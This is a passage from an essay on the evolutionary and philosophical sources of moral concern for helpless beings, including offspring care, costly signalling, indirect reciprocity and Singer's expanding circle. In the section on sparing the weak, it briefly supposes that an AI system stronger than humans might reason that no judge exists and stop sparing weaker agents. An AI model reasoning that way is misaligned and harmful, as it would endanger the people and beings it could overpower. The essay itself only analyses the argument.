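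They argue that a by-product should reliably accompany the trait that selection favoured. For example, one explanation for the very large clitoris of female spotted hyenas is that selection for aggression raised their testosterone, which also enlarged the clitoris. Nobody would accept this explanation if hyenas had become aggressive 100,000 years before the clitoris grew. Wide moral concern has a similar gap, because humans had empathy, norms and the ability to take another's perspective for tens or hundreds of thousands of years during which very few held anything like an inclusivist morality, and many people still do not. Evolved capacities that all modern humans share also cannot explain why some societies became inclusive and others did not.

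Buchanan and Powell then consider misfires, which can appear later than the trait itself. On Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children who grew up together rarely married, apparently because early closeness set off an aversion that evolved to prevent incest. Modern media might similarly set off empathy by showing people the suffering of distant strangers. Buchanan and Powell reply that seeing someone suffer is often not enough to produce empathy. Most victims of the Rwandan genocide died within arm's reach of their killers, many of whom were their neighbours. In brain studies, empathy also varies with kinship and group identity. Empathy can even make conflict worse by strengthening loyalty to one's own side.

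The delay is less damaging to the offspring-care theory if one separates the motive to help from the moral belief. The belief that all helpless outsiders have a claim to help came late, as did laws to enforce it, but parental feeling for them did not. Dolphins and monkeys sometimes act on this feeling, and the Neanderthal child with probable Down syndrome may have benefited from it. An offspring-care theorist can say that the feeling made the belief attractive without claiming that the feeling was enough to produce it. Buchanan and Powell themselves allow that empathy may be an important component or precondition of inclusivist morality.

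Buchanan and Powell also allow that a by-product can appear long after the original trait if the environment had to change first, provided that someone identifies the change and gives evidence for it. On their own theory, the change could be the easing of conditions they consider hostile to inclusive morality: physical insecurity, a high threat of parasites, severe competition between groups and a lack of institutions for peaceful cooperation. Parental feeling may have reached few outsiders under these conditions and more of them as life became safer, which would also help to explain why societies differ. To establish this, one would have to show that concern for the helpless in particular increased with security, and that trade, religion or political organisation did not produce the increase by themselves.

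Parental care is itself conditional, so we should expect that people can switch empathy off. The rodents that Preston discusses avoid pups until they give birth or become familiar with them, and human parents have sometimes killed newborns they could not raise. A response that evolved under such conditions could easily give way to fear or hatred of another group. But this also means that the cues that prompt care do not by themselves protect anyone whom the people around them have come to see as an enemy. The killers in Rwanda did not spare infants, who show those cues more plainly than anyone.

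The offspring-care account cannot explain why inclusivist morality also condemns people who fail to help someone they feel nothing for. It can explain why Bzeek wanted to care for the girl and why others found his care moving, but not why a taxpayer who had never seen her, and might have recoiled if he had, would think she had a right to care.

### Which evolved agents would lack this concern

This mechanism works only in species whose young die unless others look after them. All mammals meet this condition because their newborns depend on milk. According to *Oxytocin and the Neurobiology of Prosocial Behavior*, oxytocin occurs only in mammals, although other animals have related chemicals that serve reproduction. Many birds also feed helpless chicks. But a sea turtle buries her eggs and leaves, and an octopus guards hers and dies at about the time they hatch. If a species that reproduced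 in either way became highly intelligent and learned to cooperate, its members might keep promises and punish cheats without any impulse to comfort an infant.

For parental care to extend to outsiders, parents must also recognise their young by cues that outsiders can show. An animal that could identify its own offspring without error, perhaps by a chemical marker, might be a devoted parent and indifferent to every other infant. Species can also become less tolerant of mistakes. Cuckoos exploit other birds' mistakes by laying eggs in their nests, and some host species have evolved the ability to spot and throw out a foreign egg. Species are likely to keep relying on loose cues only where such exploitation is rare, or where stricter parents would too often reject their own young.

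A species that has helpless young and responds to loose cues of need may still extend its care no further than a bird feeding a cuckoo chick. Caring about a paralysed adult requires recognising need in a body that does not look like an infant's, and caring about future people requires imagining needs that nobody can yet show. Both take intelligence, but intelligence would not make an agent care if its ancestors never raised young. AI systems have no ancestors that raised young, so they would have parental motives only if they acquired them another way, such as through deliberate design or from human writing.

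## Helping the helpless as a signal to capable observers

An agent with no parental feelings could still gain by helping someone helpless if others were watching and wanted a dependable partner. Observers cannot see directly whether a possible spouse, colleague or ally would stay with them through a long illness, but they can see how he treats someone who has nothing to offer him. Competitive altruism means helping in order to be chosen as a partner ahead of rivals. *The benefits of being seen to help others* (Roberts, Raihani and colleagues, 2021) treats it separately from indirect reciprocity, in which the helper gains help from others rather than access to better partners.

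The idea combines two theories from biology. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle to explain ornaments such as the peacock's tail, which burden the males that carry them. Under this principle, as Bergstrom and Lachmann summarise it in *Signalling Among Relatives. I. When is signalling too costly?*, a signal can be honest if sending it burdens less desirable signallers more. Roberts (1998), in *Competitive altruism*, added partner choice. If individuals differ in generosity and can choose whom to deal with, each has a reason to be more generous than the others, and altruism can escalate.

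### Why only reliable people would help

Suppose that being chosen as a partner is worth 4, and that looking after a sick stranger is a burden of 2 for a reliable person and 6 for an unreliable one. A reliable person minds the broken nights less, while an unreliable one has to keep pretending to be patient. If observers choose partners only from among those who help, a reliable person gains 2 by helping and an unreliable person loses 2. Only reliable people help, so observers are right to trust helpers. Helping is then a costly signal, an act that reveals a hidden quality because people who lack that quality would lose more than they gain by doing it.

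The signal can also work if everyone loses the same amount by helping. Suppose each helper loses 3, and a reliable person gains 4 from a partnership while an unreliable one gains only 2 before his partner finds him out. The reliable person ends up 1 ahead and the unreliable person 1 behind.

Gintis, Smith and Bowles (2001) worked out in *Costly Signaling and Cooperation* when such a signal stays honest in a group. In their model, each member can make a sacrifice to benefit the others, and each then chooses one ally. If only reliable people help, they share all the alliances. If each alliance is worth s and a fraction p of the group is reliable, a helper can expect s/p. The signal is honest when s/p is more than a reliable person loses by helping and less than an unreliable person would lose.

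If s is 1 and a quarter of the group is reliable, each helper attracts four allies on average and gains 4, as in the example. With helping costs of 2 for reliable people and 6 for unreliable people, the signal stays honest as long as between a sixth and a half of the group is reliable. When less than a sixth is reliable, each helper attracts more than six allies, so unreliable people start helping too. Even reliable people lose by helping once they make up more than half of the group, because each helper then attracts fewer than two allies.

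Observers must also gain enough to make watching worthwhile. Suppose a reliable ally is worth 10 more than an unreliable one. If three quarters of the group are unreliable, an observer who finds out who helps can gain up to 7.5 on average over choosing an ally at random. If only one person in twenty is unreliable, the average gain is at most 0.5, and people may not bother to watch. A group in which nobody helps and nobody watches is also stable, so the theory does not predict that every society will have this kind of help.

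Helping can signal that someone is reliable even when it is not a sacrifice. Gintis and colleagues show that reliable people can lose nothing by helping, or even benefit, as long as unreliable people would lose more than they gained. The anthropologist Cronk also points out that some honest signals require no sacrifice. Mohamed Bzeek may have found it rewarding to care for his foster daughter, but his neighbours could still have learned from it that he was dependable, since most people would have found it exhausting.

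### What a helpless recipient adds

Someone who helps a healthy neighbour may simply expect a favour in return. Suppose the neighbour will probably repay 7, a paralysed stranger can repay nothing, and the costs of helping are 2 and 6, as before.

| Recipient | Helper | Gain if nobody is watching | Gain if helping also wins a partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy neighbour | Reliable | 5 | 9 |
| Healthy neighbour | Unreliable | 1 | 5 |
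| Paralysed stranger | Reliable | −2 | 2 |
| Paralysed stranger | Unreliable | −6 | −2 |

An observer learns nothing from seeing someone help a neighbour who can repay them, because even an unreliable person would do it. Helping a stranger who cannot repay is more informative because hope of repayment cannot explain it. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak cite an experiment that fits this reasoning in *Cooperate without looking* (2015). Participants cooperated more with people who had earlier cooperated with a third person while believing that nobody would have a chance to return the favour.

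The same reasoning applies to animals and to future people. Observers only have to see the helper, so someone who gives up income to protect people born two centuries from now could also show that she is dependable. Signalling can therefore explain help for recipients who show none of the cues that prompt parental care.

Help stops being evidence of a person's reliability if it requires too little sacrifice or brings too large a reward. An unreliable person will make a small donation that costs him 1 to gain a partnership worth 4. He will also sit at a bedside, a sacrifice of 6, if a film of him doing so wins admirers who bring him 8. Observers who understand this may give more credit for kindness they discover by accident than for kindness the helper announces.

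### Helping without counting the cost

People tend to trust a colleague who agrees at once to read a draft more than one who first asks how long it is. Hoffman and colleagues explain this with a model called the envelope game. In each round, an envelope contains the amount that one player, the helper, could gain by letting her partner down. She can open it before deciding whether to cooperate. The partner sees whether she looked and what she did, and then decides whether to continue.

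Suppose cooperation gives the helper and the partner 2 each per round. The envelope contains 4 with probability 9/10 and 20 with probability 1/10. A betrayal reduces the partner's payoff by 30. If the partner wants to continue, there is another round with probability 3/4, so steady cooperation lasts four rounds on average and is worth 8 to the helper.

A helper who looks will cooperate when she finds a temptation of 4 and defect when she finds 20, because the relationship is worth 8 to her. Her partner would lose an average of 1.2 a round, so he does better to leave as soon as he sees her open an envelope. A helper who does not look knows only that the average temptation is 5.6, so she does better to cooperate. She misses an occasional 20 but keeps her partner. This reasoning works when the relationship is worth more than the average temptation but less than the largest, and when the partner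 would lose more from rare betrayals than he gains from cooperation the rest of the time.

Hoffman and colleagues also simulated populations that started with random mixes of strategies and gradually adopted the more successful ones. Cooperation without looking could emerge in this way, so people don't have to work out its advantages to adopt it. Some populations instead settled on constant defection. Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game*, showed that not looking can also make someone a more attractive partner in a game played only once.

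The partner in the envelope game can leave, so he is able to reciprocate. The model bears on helpless people only if capable observers learn from how someone treats them. In one variant, the helper can check how likely the relationship is to continue. Someone who never checks will treat a stranger she will not meet again as well as she treats a friend. Similarly, a carer who never asks whether a patient will recover would be a good partner for anyone who might one day become incurably ill.

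Hoffman and colleagues think authentic altruism is possible because people who attend only to the needs of others earn more trust than people who consider what they will gain, and the benefits of this trust can outweigh the risks they take. Bzeek may therefore not have been thinking about his reputation, even if reputation helped such devotion spread among his ancestors. Someone with this disposition would also keep helping when nobody was watching.

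The disposition could still fade if circumstances changed permanently. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that a person may fall out of love after becoming unexpectedly successful, because her alternatives have improved for good, but not after a single temptation. By the same reasoning, if the members of a population no longer needed partners, selection would stop favouring people who help without looking.

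Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) tested the idea with real money in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*. Participants decided whether to pay to help another person and could check the cost first. Observers then decided how much money to entrust to them. Participants checked the cost less often, and decided faster, when they knew observers would learn how they had made the decision. Those who helped without calculating also proved more trustworthy.

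Engeler and Raihani (2024) repeated the test in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*. They planned for 1,306 deciders in each experiment, half of them observed while deciding. Helpers who had not checked the cost again proved more trustworthy. But the evidence that observers trusted them more was mixed, and the signal brings no reward unless observers respond to it. Among people who paid to punish someone else's selfishness, checking the cost made no such difference.

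Hoffman and colleagues also cite research in which people who decided quickly cooperated more. Bouwmeester and colleagues (2017) tried to replicate one of those results and found no sign that time pressure makes people cooperate. Among participants who obeyed the time limits, those under pressure contributed about 10 percentage points more, but this difference probably comes from which participants managed to obey. The result weakens the claim that people are cooperative by instinct. It weakens the signalling account less, since a quick decision can be evidence that someone is reliable even if deciding quickly doesn't make her so.

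### Evidence that people compete to be generous

In 2006 Charlie Hardy and Mark Van Vugt published three experiments in which members of small groups could benefit either themselves or the group. People were more generous when the others could see what they contributed. The most generous members gained the highest status, and others most often preferred them as partners. Contributing brought more status when it required a greater sacrifice.

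A later experiment examined what happens when people can be chosen as partners as well as seen. Barclay and Willer (2007), in *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans*, had people play a cooperative game in front of someone who would later play with one of them. Players tried to outdo each other in generosity when this person could choose between them, which supports Roberts's idea of escalation. In both sets of experiments, though, the people who received help were other players who could also give it, so the results do not show that anyone competes by helping the helpless.

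*(Mis)perceiving cooperativeness*, a review, reports that people trust charity donors more and choose them more often as partners. Donors are often more cooperative in later games, although at least one study found otherwise. The review also reports that people who cooperate in one kind of game tend to cooperate in others. Kindness to a stranger can signal that someone would be a reliable partner only if people are consistent in this way.

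In 2015, Nichola Raihani and Sarah Smith looked for competitive giving outside the laboratory, on online fundraising pages where each donor can see what earlier donors gave. After someone made a large donation, men gave more if that donor was a man and the fundraiser was an attractive woman. Women showed no matching response to attractive men. The men seemed to want to impress the fundraiser, although the money went to charity. The result is therefore better evidence of competition for mates than of competition for partners in general, and we can learn little from it about concern for the people the charities helped.

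None of these studies involved a burden like Bzeek's or measured whether donors later gained more than they gave. *Competitive Altruism*, a chapter on the theory, observes that people turn to their families for practical, financial and emotional help, especially when helping demands a lot. If admiration reliably made up for the burden of years of care, people could turn to strangers as well.

### Where signalled help goes

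Helping the helpless can signal dependability only to observers who want dependable partners and notice who helps. These observers could in principle be AI systems choosing among one another. Carers are at a disadvantage because they do most of their work at home, where few people see it. Gintis and colleagues describe a much more public form of generosity among the Meriam of the Torres Strait, whose young men gain a reputation as hunters by supplying turtles for feasts. An average of about 175 people attended each of 54 feasts. A man who fed a paralysed neighbour every evening might work harder than the hunter but be seen by only a few people.

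The signalling model also does not determine who benefits. Gintis and colleagues point out that the conditions for an honest signal are the same whether the act helps others, harms them or does nothing for them. People can show strength by brawling, or wealth by destroying their own property, as some Kwakiutl chiefs did at competitive feasts. Some Meriam men show their skill by spearing fish that provide little food.

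Cruelty can reveal loyalty in the same way that kindness reveals reliability. Suppose a group at war wants allies who will never side with the enemy. Attacking an enemy village lowers a loyal member's welfare by 2 units, and that of a wavering member with friends there by 6. If gaining the group's trust raises welfare by 4 units, only loyal members attack, and the group learns whom to rely on. A member who nursed a wounded enemy child might lose the group's trust, even if everyone could see the child was helpless. Signalling can therefore protect outsiders or endanger them, depending on what observers want from a partner.

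Gintis and colleagues give several reasons why helpful signals might displace harmful ones. Observers may prefer allies who have already benefited them, a gift of food draws a crowd, and groups whose members signal by helping may outlast other groups. These reasons fit a turtle feast better than the care of a paralysed stranger, which feeds no observer, draws no crowd and adds nothing to the group's strength. Gintis and colleagues also suggest that public help may predict private help. This reason does apply to care, because an observer who watches someone nurse a stranger learns how the carer might treat her if she fell ill.

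Observers who reward kindness may ignore how much good it does. If an act is a burden of 2 units for a reliable person and 6 for an unreliable one, it distinguishes them equally well whether the recipient gains 1 unit or 100. A volunteer who spends a week abroad building a wall badly may impress people more than one who pays local builders to do it properly. Engeler and Raihani expected observers to trust helpers less if the helpers first checked how much their help would achieve, which would discourage checking. Their results were mixed, so helpers may lose little trust by checking. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that people want others to weigh the consequences for those affected and object only to weighing the consequences for oneself.

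### The peacock's tail objection

Buchanan and Powell reject a signalling explanation of inclusivist morality in a section titled "Morality Is Not Like a Peacock's Tail". On this explanation, people who care about distant strangers and animals are showing possible mates that they have altruism to spare, much as a peacock shows that it can survive despite its tail. Buchanan and Powell think a defender would have to show that inclusivist morality brings an advantage in sexual competition that outweighs its disadvantages elsewhere in life, and that the morality spread because of this advantage. They consider neither claim plausible enough to deserve serious attention.

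The argument is brief and addresses only mate choice. Partner choice is a broader theory, since people of any age or sex may need friends, employers and allies. The reward also doesn't have to be more children, because generosity can spread by imitation too. People do trust donors and prefer them as partners, which is some evidence for a weaker version of the first claim, but nobody has shown that donors gain more than they give up.

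The second claim remains a problem for partner-choice theories. Like by-product explanations, they do not by themselves explain the delay, since people must have chosen partners for as long as they have lived in groups. A defender could answer that groups with and without signalling can both be stable, or that people need signals more when they deal with many strangers in cities and markets. Either answer might explain the delay, but it would need evidence that help for the helpless spread where people had more choice of partners, and that the greater choice caused the spread.

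A further difficulty is that inclusivist morality works partly through laws and public spending. A taxpayer who funds disability care because the law requires it reveals nothing about his character, since unreliable people pay the same tax. Someone who helps to stand out also has no reason to want everybody else to help. In Gintis and colleagues' model, helping stops benefiting the helper once too many people do it.

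People can still signal by campaigning for such laws. Hoffman and colleagues similarly argue that people who advocate banning something as taboo gain trust while society bears the burden. Campaigning could explain some public support, but a voter gains no reputation from a secret ballot. Like parental feeling, partner choice can help explain why people admire a man like Bzeek, but not why they would think his foster daughter had a right to care.

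## Help repaid by someone other than the one helped

A healthy woman who looks after a sick neighbour may later fall ill and need the same care. If people in her village nurse only those who nursed others when they were well, she has a reason to help the neighbour now, even if the neighbour dies and can never repay her. This is a kind of indirect reciprocity in which the helper may later need the same help she gives.

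The table lists three arrangements in which A helps B and C later repays A. C has a reason to repay A because other people will treat C by the same rule.

| Arrangement | Who receives help (B) | Who repays the helper (C) | What C risks by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness insurance | A sick neighbour | People who are well when the helper is ill | Having no one to nurse them |
| Support for the old | People now too old to work | The next generation of workers | Poverty in their own old age |
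| Sparing the weak | A weaker agent | A stronger agent that spares the helper | Destruction by an agent stronger still |

### Insurance against illness

People who hunt, gather and garden for their food lose a lot of working time to illness and injury. According to *Productivity loss associated with functional disability in a contemporary small-scale subsistence population*, more than 60% of the Shiwiar of Ecuador have had an impairment that interfered with their work for at least a month. Sugiyama (2004), in *Patterns of Shiwiar health insults indicate that provisioning during health crises reduces juvenile mortality*, examined their childhood illnesses and injuries. About half of those for whom he had data on duration had suffered one that would probably have killed them without prolonged help. More than 80% were born after a parent had survived one, so most of them might never have existed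 if nobody had looked after their parents.

These figures suggest that care for the sick has a large effect on survival, but they don't show who provided it. Close relatives would have reason to help a sick child even without repayment. A study of the Ache of Paraguay, who lived as full-time hunter-gatherers until the 1970s, gives better evidence about help from outside the family. In *It's a Wonderful Life*, Gurven, Allen-Arave and colleagues (2000) recorded 380 food distributions on a reservation with 117 residents. They also asked 50 adults about the last time they were hurt badly enough to stay in bed, and who gave them food then.

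Thirty-nine adults described such an episode, which typically lasted three or four days. On average they received 3.3 items of food from 2.4 people, 1.7 of whom were from outside the nuclear family. Those who usually gave away a larger share of what they produced received more food from more people when they were ill. How much they produced mattered less. People who produced little but gave most of it away received more help than productive people who kept more for themselves, although the productive people had given away about four times as much food by weight.

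That comparison is fragile because only three people in the sample were both productive and stingy. Gurven and colleagues also compared totals, so a sick man's helpers may have been repaying food he had once given them. Two people had been ill for much longer, one for two months and the other for four years, and each reported help from nine people. Both were generous sharers, so nobody knows how a stingy person would have fared in a long illness.

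Gurven and colleagues also simulated 20 people over 50 periods to find out when generosity benefits the giver. Productive people made 10 units of food per period and others made 5, and generous people gave away three quarters of what they made. When everyone had a 30% chance of falling ill in each period, generosity benefited the giver even if each generous helper gave a sick generous person just 1 extra unit. When the chance of illness was 10%, the productive but stingy did best if helpers gave 1 extra unit, but the generous did better if helpers gave 2.

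The simulation assumes that people feed generous people who are ill. Gurven and colleagues explain this by adding that the patient will share food again after recovering. Anthropology News similarly explains risk pooling by noting that a needy person you keep going today can help you tomorrow. But this return comes from the patient herself, so it disappears if she will not recover. Gurven and colleagues therefore expect terminally ill people to get little help, however generous they have been.

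Repayment by a third person could remove this limit. Suppose villagers feed anyone who is dying, unless that person refused to feed others who were dying. A man who feeds his dying neighbour can then expect food when he is dying himself, from people who want the same for themselves. This works even if the neighbour never recovers, but the villagers must remember who helped and expect the custom to outlast them.

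People will join such an arrangement only if their risks are similar enough. Suppose caring for a patient burdens the helpers by 3 units in total and benefits the patient by 10, and everyone shares the work equally. If members fall ill one year in ten on average, each gives 0.3 a year, and someone with an average risk receives 1. A man who falls ill only one year in fifty also gives 0.3 but receives 0.2, so he would do better to leave. If the healthiest people leave, the average risk among the rest rises, and others may then want to leave too. *Generalised reciprocity and reputation in the theory of cooperation* (Abell and Reyniers, 2000) studies a repeated game in which the need for help arises at random, and finds that mutual help can last only if players do not differ too much in how likely they are to need it.

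A woman paralysed from birth is at the far end of this range. If she needs care every year, a village of 30 helpers could provide it for 0.1 a year each, which is a small burden. But self-interested villagers would still gain by leaving her out. They would want a rule that covers paralysed adults, since they might become paralysed themselves, but they could protect themselves with less effort by covering only people who had once contributed. Parents might prefer a broader rule as protection by proxy, in case they had a disabled child. Real villagers can use what they know about their own risks when choosing a rule, whereas Rawls's veil of ignorance would make them choose without knowing their own place in society.

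### Cooperation between generations

Old age is a more predictable risk than illness. Suppose Ada is old, Ben is working, and Cara is a child who will be working when Ben is old. A worker who supports an old person loses 3 units, and the old person gains 10. Ada will be dead by the time Ben needs help, so she cannot repay him.

Suppose also that workers follow the standing rule, supporting every old person except those who, without good reason, refused to support their own elders. If Ben supports Ada, he gives up 3 now and receives 10 from Cara later, so he ends up 7 ahead. If he refuses, he keeps the 3 but gets nothing in old age. Cara will be in the same position, because her old age depends on workers who are not yet born. If Ada abandoned her own parents, Ben can refuse her and still receive Cara's support, so one generation's refusal need not end support for later ones.

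An arrangement in which nobody supports the old is also stable, because a worker who supported them alone would lose 3 and get nothing back. The philosopher Kevin Sauvé raised the related objection that no generation will ever start saving for the next if each will do so only if earlier generations also saved. People can avoid this problem by making an exception for the first old generation, which receives support without having given any.

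Joseph Heath used this kind of model to defend theories that base justice on cooperation. In *Intergenerational and intragenerational cooperation*, Heath (2025) recalls a debate with consequentialists, who judge rules by their outcomes. They argued that a society lasting many generations cannot be a system of cooperation, because future people cannot return the benefits they receive. Heath answered that indirect reciprocity can link the generations. If he is right, a theory that justifies norms by mutual advantage can include duties between people who never meet.

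Heath's main example is retirement. Workers in rich countries give up about 20% of their earnings and expect to live in relative comfort without working for another 18 years on average. Younger people have to produce what retirees consume, even though retirees may think of themselves as living on their savings. Younger people could refuse, for instance by letting inflation destroy the value of those savings.

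Pensions pass benefits from younger people to older ones, whereas concern for future people requires the reverse. Lee (2014), in *Intergenerational Transfers, Social Arrangements, Life Histories, and the Elderly*, describes how parents' help to their offspring passes down the generations and never returns to earlier ones. But younger people can withdraw support from old people who leave too little behind. *Mutual advantage contractarianism and future generations* (1999) gives the example of you, your daughter and your nephew. Your nephew will look after your daughter in her old age only if he has £10,000 in the bank. She knows this, so she will look after you only if you set the money aside for him. If paying for your own care would cost more than £10,000, you are better off saving the money for him. Your nephew can in effect punish you for spending the money, even if you die before he is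 born.

In *Intergenerational Cooperation and Distributive Justice* (1997), Heath makes a similar argument about using up resources. People who ran down the economy's productive resources could expect the next generation to stop cooperating with them, so self-interest would restrain them even without a sense of duty to posterity.

### Harms that skip generations, and the last generation

Some harms do not affect the next generation. Suppose each generation can save 1 by burying toxic waste in cheap drums that will leak in two centuries and cost the people living then 20. The people hurt by the leak can withhold support only from their own elders, who may have buried nothing. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner calls the extreme case the "pure intergenerational problem". Corvino's *Why we need future generations* explains that generations in this case never interact, so each can gain at the expense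 of later ones and nobody can hold it to account.

Heath could answer that workers may add conditions to their support. He writes that there is no limit in principle to the issues generations could negotiate in this way, and gives population policy as an example. If Cara's generation supported only old people who had stored their waste safely, Ben would save 1 by using cheap drums and lose 10 in old age. The threat would be credible, since Cara would save 3 by carrying it out.

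It is hard to see why anyone would adopt this condition, since everyone alive would save 1 by dropping it and the people it protects have no say. Heath argues that a cooperative arrangement, once settled, determines what is rational for every generation, so people will not renegotiate it. This may explain why a safe-storage rule would last, but it applies equally to a rule that ignores the waste. Reciprocity could therefore help enforce a concern for distant generations that people already had for another reason, but it would not create that concern.

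Corvino argues that unborn people benefit us before they exist, and so have something to offer. Investors paid for the Channel Tunnel partly because they expected later generations to use it, and the builders earned wages as a result. On this view, people now alive have reason to want later generations to be numerous and well off enough to be customers. But people now alive benefit from the expectation, so they lose nothing from a hidden harm that will appear long after their investments have paid off. Gentile and Sacconi (2026) report that philosophers still disagree about how far reciprocity can support justice between generations.

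The arrangement has a problem if people know which generation will be the last. If Cara knew that nobody would be born after her, she would gain nothing by supporting Ben. Ben would foresee this and refuse to support Ada, and the same reasoning would apply to each earlier generation, back to the present. Heath replies that cooperation can survive if people are uncertain when the end will come. In this example, supporting an old person is worthwhile as long as there is more than a 30% chance that workers will later do the same for you.

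Support between generations can begin to break down even if the world is not about to end. Heath gives the example of Canadian baby boomers who wanted to abandon the national pension plan in the 1990s. They had contributed so little that they expected younger workers to refuse to pay for their benefits, which gave them a reason to stop contributing.

### Sparing the weak for fear of the strong

The same reasoning can apply when one agent has power over another. Suppose an agent would gain 1 by destroying a weaker one, but might later meet a stronger agent that could destroy it, for a loss of 20. Some stronger agents may act as judges, sparing those that spared the weak and destroying those that did not. If the chance of meeting a judge is p, sparing the weaker agent avoids an expected loss of 20p but gives up the gain of 1. Sparing it is therefore the better choice if p is above 5%, although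 the weaker agent can neither reward nor punish anyone.

An agent is less likely to meet a judge than to meet somebody stronger. If it thinks it has a 20% chance of meeting a stronger agent, it should spare the weak only if it also thinks that more than a quarter of stronger agents are judges. Stronger agents that spare everyone or destroy everyone give it no reason to change its behaviour. The judge must also be able to find out what the agent did, which may be difficult if no victims survived.

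Judges need their own reasons to destroy some agents and spare others. A judge gains 1 by destroying an agent that has destroyed others, so its threat to do so is believable. But it gives up 1 by sparing an agent with a good record, and a selfish judge would do this only if its own chance of meeting a higher judge were above 5%.

Universal selfishness is also an equilibrium, which means that no agent can do better by changing its behaviour alone. If every agent destroys weaker agents regardless of their past behaviour, an agent that spares a weaker one gives up a payoff of 1 and gets no protection in return. All except the strongest might prefer mutual restraint, but none could create it alone. The argument therefore shows only that restraint can last among selfish agents, not that they will ever begin it.

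An agent sure that nobody stronger exists has no reason to spare anyone. If every agent knew its rank, the second strongest would expect the strongest to destroy it however it behaved, so it would have no reason for restraint either, and so on down to the weakest. Uncertainty can prevent this, as it can with the last generation, but it may fade. Suppose an agent begins with a 20% belief that a judge exists, and that any judge has a 50% chance of revealing itself in each century. If none appears, the belief should fall to about 11% after one century, 6% after two and 3% after three, by which time the agent no longer gains by sparing others. An AI system that had become stronger than humans might reason this way.

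Even where the argument works, it mainly supports restraint that requires little sacrifice. If sparing the weaker agent meant losing 10, the chance of meeting a judge would have to exceed 50%. People who wanted to satisfy a judge would also not know whether it cared about how they treated other people, pigs or insects. If it cared only about beings that can make agreements, the argument would give a farmer no reason to treat his ox well.

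### Agents who never meet

Some versions of the argument replace the meeting with reasoning about agents too far away to contact. Each agent considers what the others would decide if they reasoned as it does, and follows a norm it would want all of them to follow. Such cooperation is called "acausal" because no agent's choice causes another's. One proposed norm is that nobody should cross another's boundary, such as a body, a home or a planet, without consent. Very different kinds of agents have boundaries they want others to respect, so they might reach this norm independently.

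This version needs several further assumptions. There must be enough such agents, which is easier to believe if the universe is very large. They must reason similarly enough, or be able to predict one another's reasoning, and they must arrive at the same norm. Each agent must also treat its own choice as evidence that others will choose similarly, and count this in favour of the choice. Many decision theorists dispute that last step because they think an agent should count only what its choice causes.

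The agent must also want something from the others. Suppose it loses 1 unit of value by sparing a weak neighbour, and would value the survival of weak creatures in distant regions at 20. If sparing the neighbour raises its estimate of their chance of survival by 10 percentage points, that increase is worth 2 to it. If it does not care about those creatures, the increase is worth nothing to it. It might still spare its neighbour if distant agents who cared about the weak would do something else it wanted in exchange, but the neighbour's protection would then depend on the concern of those distant agents. An agent that thought it might be weak itself would have a reason of its own to spare the weak, which an agent certain of its strength would lack.

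### Positions no helper could come to occupy

An adult may become ill, old or weaker than someone else, so she can gain from rules that protect people in those positions. But she will never be an infant again, so feeding a stranger's baby does not insure her against anything. She may want a rule that protects her own future children, but only if she already cares about them. Similarly, an adult born without a disability cannot become someone disabled from birth. Mohamed Bzeek could have become paralysed, blind and deaf, and would then have needed the care he gave his foster daughter. A rule limited to former contributors would have covered him but not her.

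People alive today will never be in the position of an ox or of someone born two centuries from now. Someone who expected to be reborn as an animal would have a selfish reason to want people to treat animals well, but most accounts of self-interest do not assume rebirth. A powerful judge might protect animals or future people, but only if it happened to care about them.

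## Reasoning and institutions that extend moral status

Insurance, reputation and parental feeling give a taxpayer little reason to fund the care of a stranger disabled from birth. Yet many people support such spending and would say the stranger has a right to the care. Buchanan and Powell think people came to such views partly by reasoning about whom their moral rules should cover, and that they reason this way more readily when they feel safe.

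### Four features that selection for cooperation does not predict

Buchanan and Powell call the breadth of present-day morality the "inclusivist anomaly" because natural selection for cooperation within groups would not lead us to expect it.

Many people now believe that morality limits what we may do to animals, whatever humans want. Governments ban blood sports, restrict animal experiments and spend money on enforcement. Early human groups needed animals for meat, skin and bone, and later for labour, so a group that limited its use of them for the animals' sake would have been at a disadvantage against competing groups.

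Many people also universalise their moral judgments. They think an act that is wrong when done to one person is wrong when done to anyone, unless there is a morally relevant difference, and they do not count race, sex or religion as one. Universal rules within a group could help its members cooperate. But a group that also applied them to outsiders would have been vulnerable to enemies who did not, and would have given up the gains from exploiting weaker groups.

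Human rights give each person claims on her own government even where local law denies them, and they forbid some ways of winning a war. Moral status also extends to people who can neither help nor threaten anyone. A government might raise its country's productivity by withdrawing support from some disabled people, but few would accept this as a reason to do it.

Moral concern for animals and for people with no power to help or harm is a better test of a cooperative theory than universal judgments or human rights are. Foreigners and members of oppressed minorities can work, trade and fight, so a theorist might explain those judgments and rights as cooperation on a larger scale.

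### Kitcher's wider circle of cooperators

The philosopher Philip Kitcher comes close to such an explanation in *The Ethical Project* (2011). He holds that the function of ethics is to remedy "altruism failures", in which people do not take account of one another's wishes. Buchanan and Powell interpret him as saying that morality progresses when a solution benefits both sides of a conflict. On this view, people have reason to include those they once left out because excluding them has become dangerous. Kitcher points out that technology increasingly enables the poor and oppressed to retaliate violently.

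Suppose a rich country gains 10 by exploiting a poor one and could gain 6 by trading with it fairly. If exploitation carries a chance p of retaliation that would cost the rich country 40, its expected gain from exploitation is 10 − 40p. This is less than 6 when p is above 10%, so self-interest then favours fair treatment. A severely disabled person can neither provide gains from trade nor retaliate, so self-interest gives nobody a reason to treat her fairly.

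Buchanan and Powell doubt that the argument works even for the poor. The harm from global inequality falls mostly on the poor, and exploited groups often cannot make life unpleasant enough for their exploiters to force change. They add that, on their interpretation of Kitcher, granting basic rights to disabled people or very young children would not count as moral progress.

Kitcher recognises that animals are a problem for his account. He suggests that domestication created a larger cooperative society, and that we have come to endorse the interests of its animal members. But cooperation does not explain why people would endorse the interests of a dairy cow or a plough ox beyond keeping the animal productive.

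### How consistency widens sympathy

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin argued that selection produced sympathy within the group and that reasoning carried it beyond the group. As small tribes united into nations, he wrote, "the simplest reason" would tell each person to extend his sympathies to fellow citizens he had never met. After that, only an artificial barrier would keep him from extending them to people of every nation and race.

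Peter Singer developed the idea that reasoning can widen moral concern in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He argues that people who live together have to justify their conduct to one another, and "it benefits me" will not persuade anybody else. They therefore learn to give reasons that apply to anyone in the same position, and can then ask why a rule should stop at the edge of the group. Singer thinks moral concern should extend to every being that can suffer or enjoy its life.

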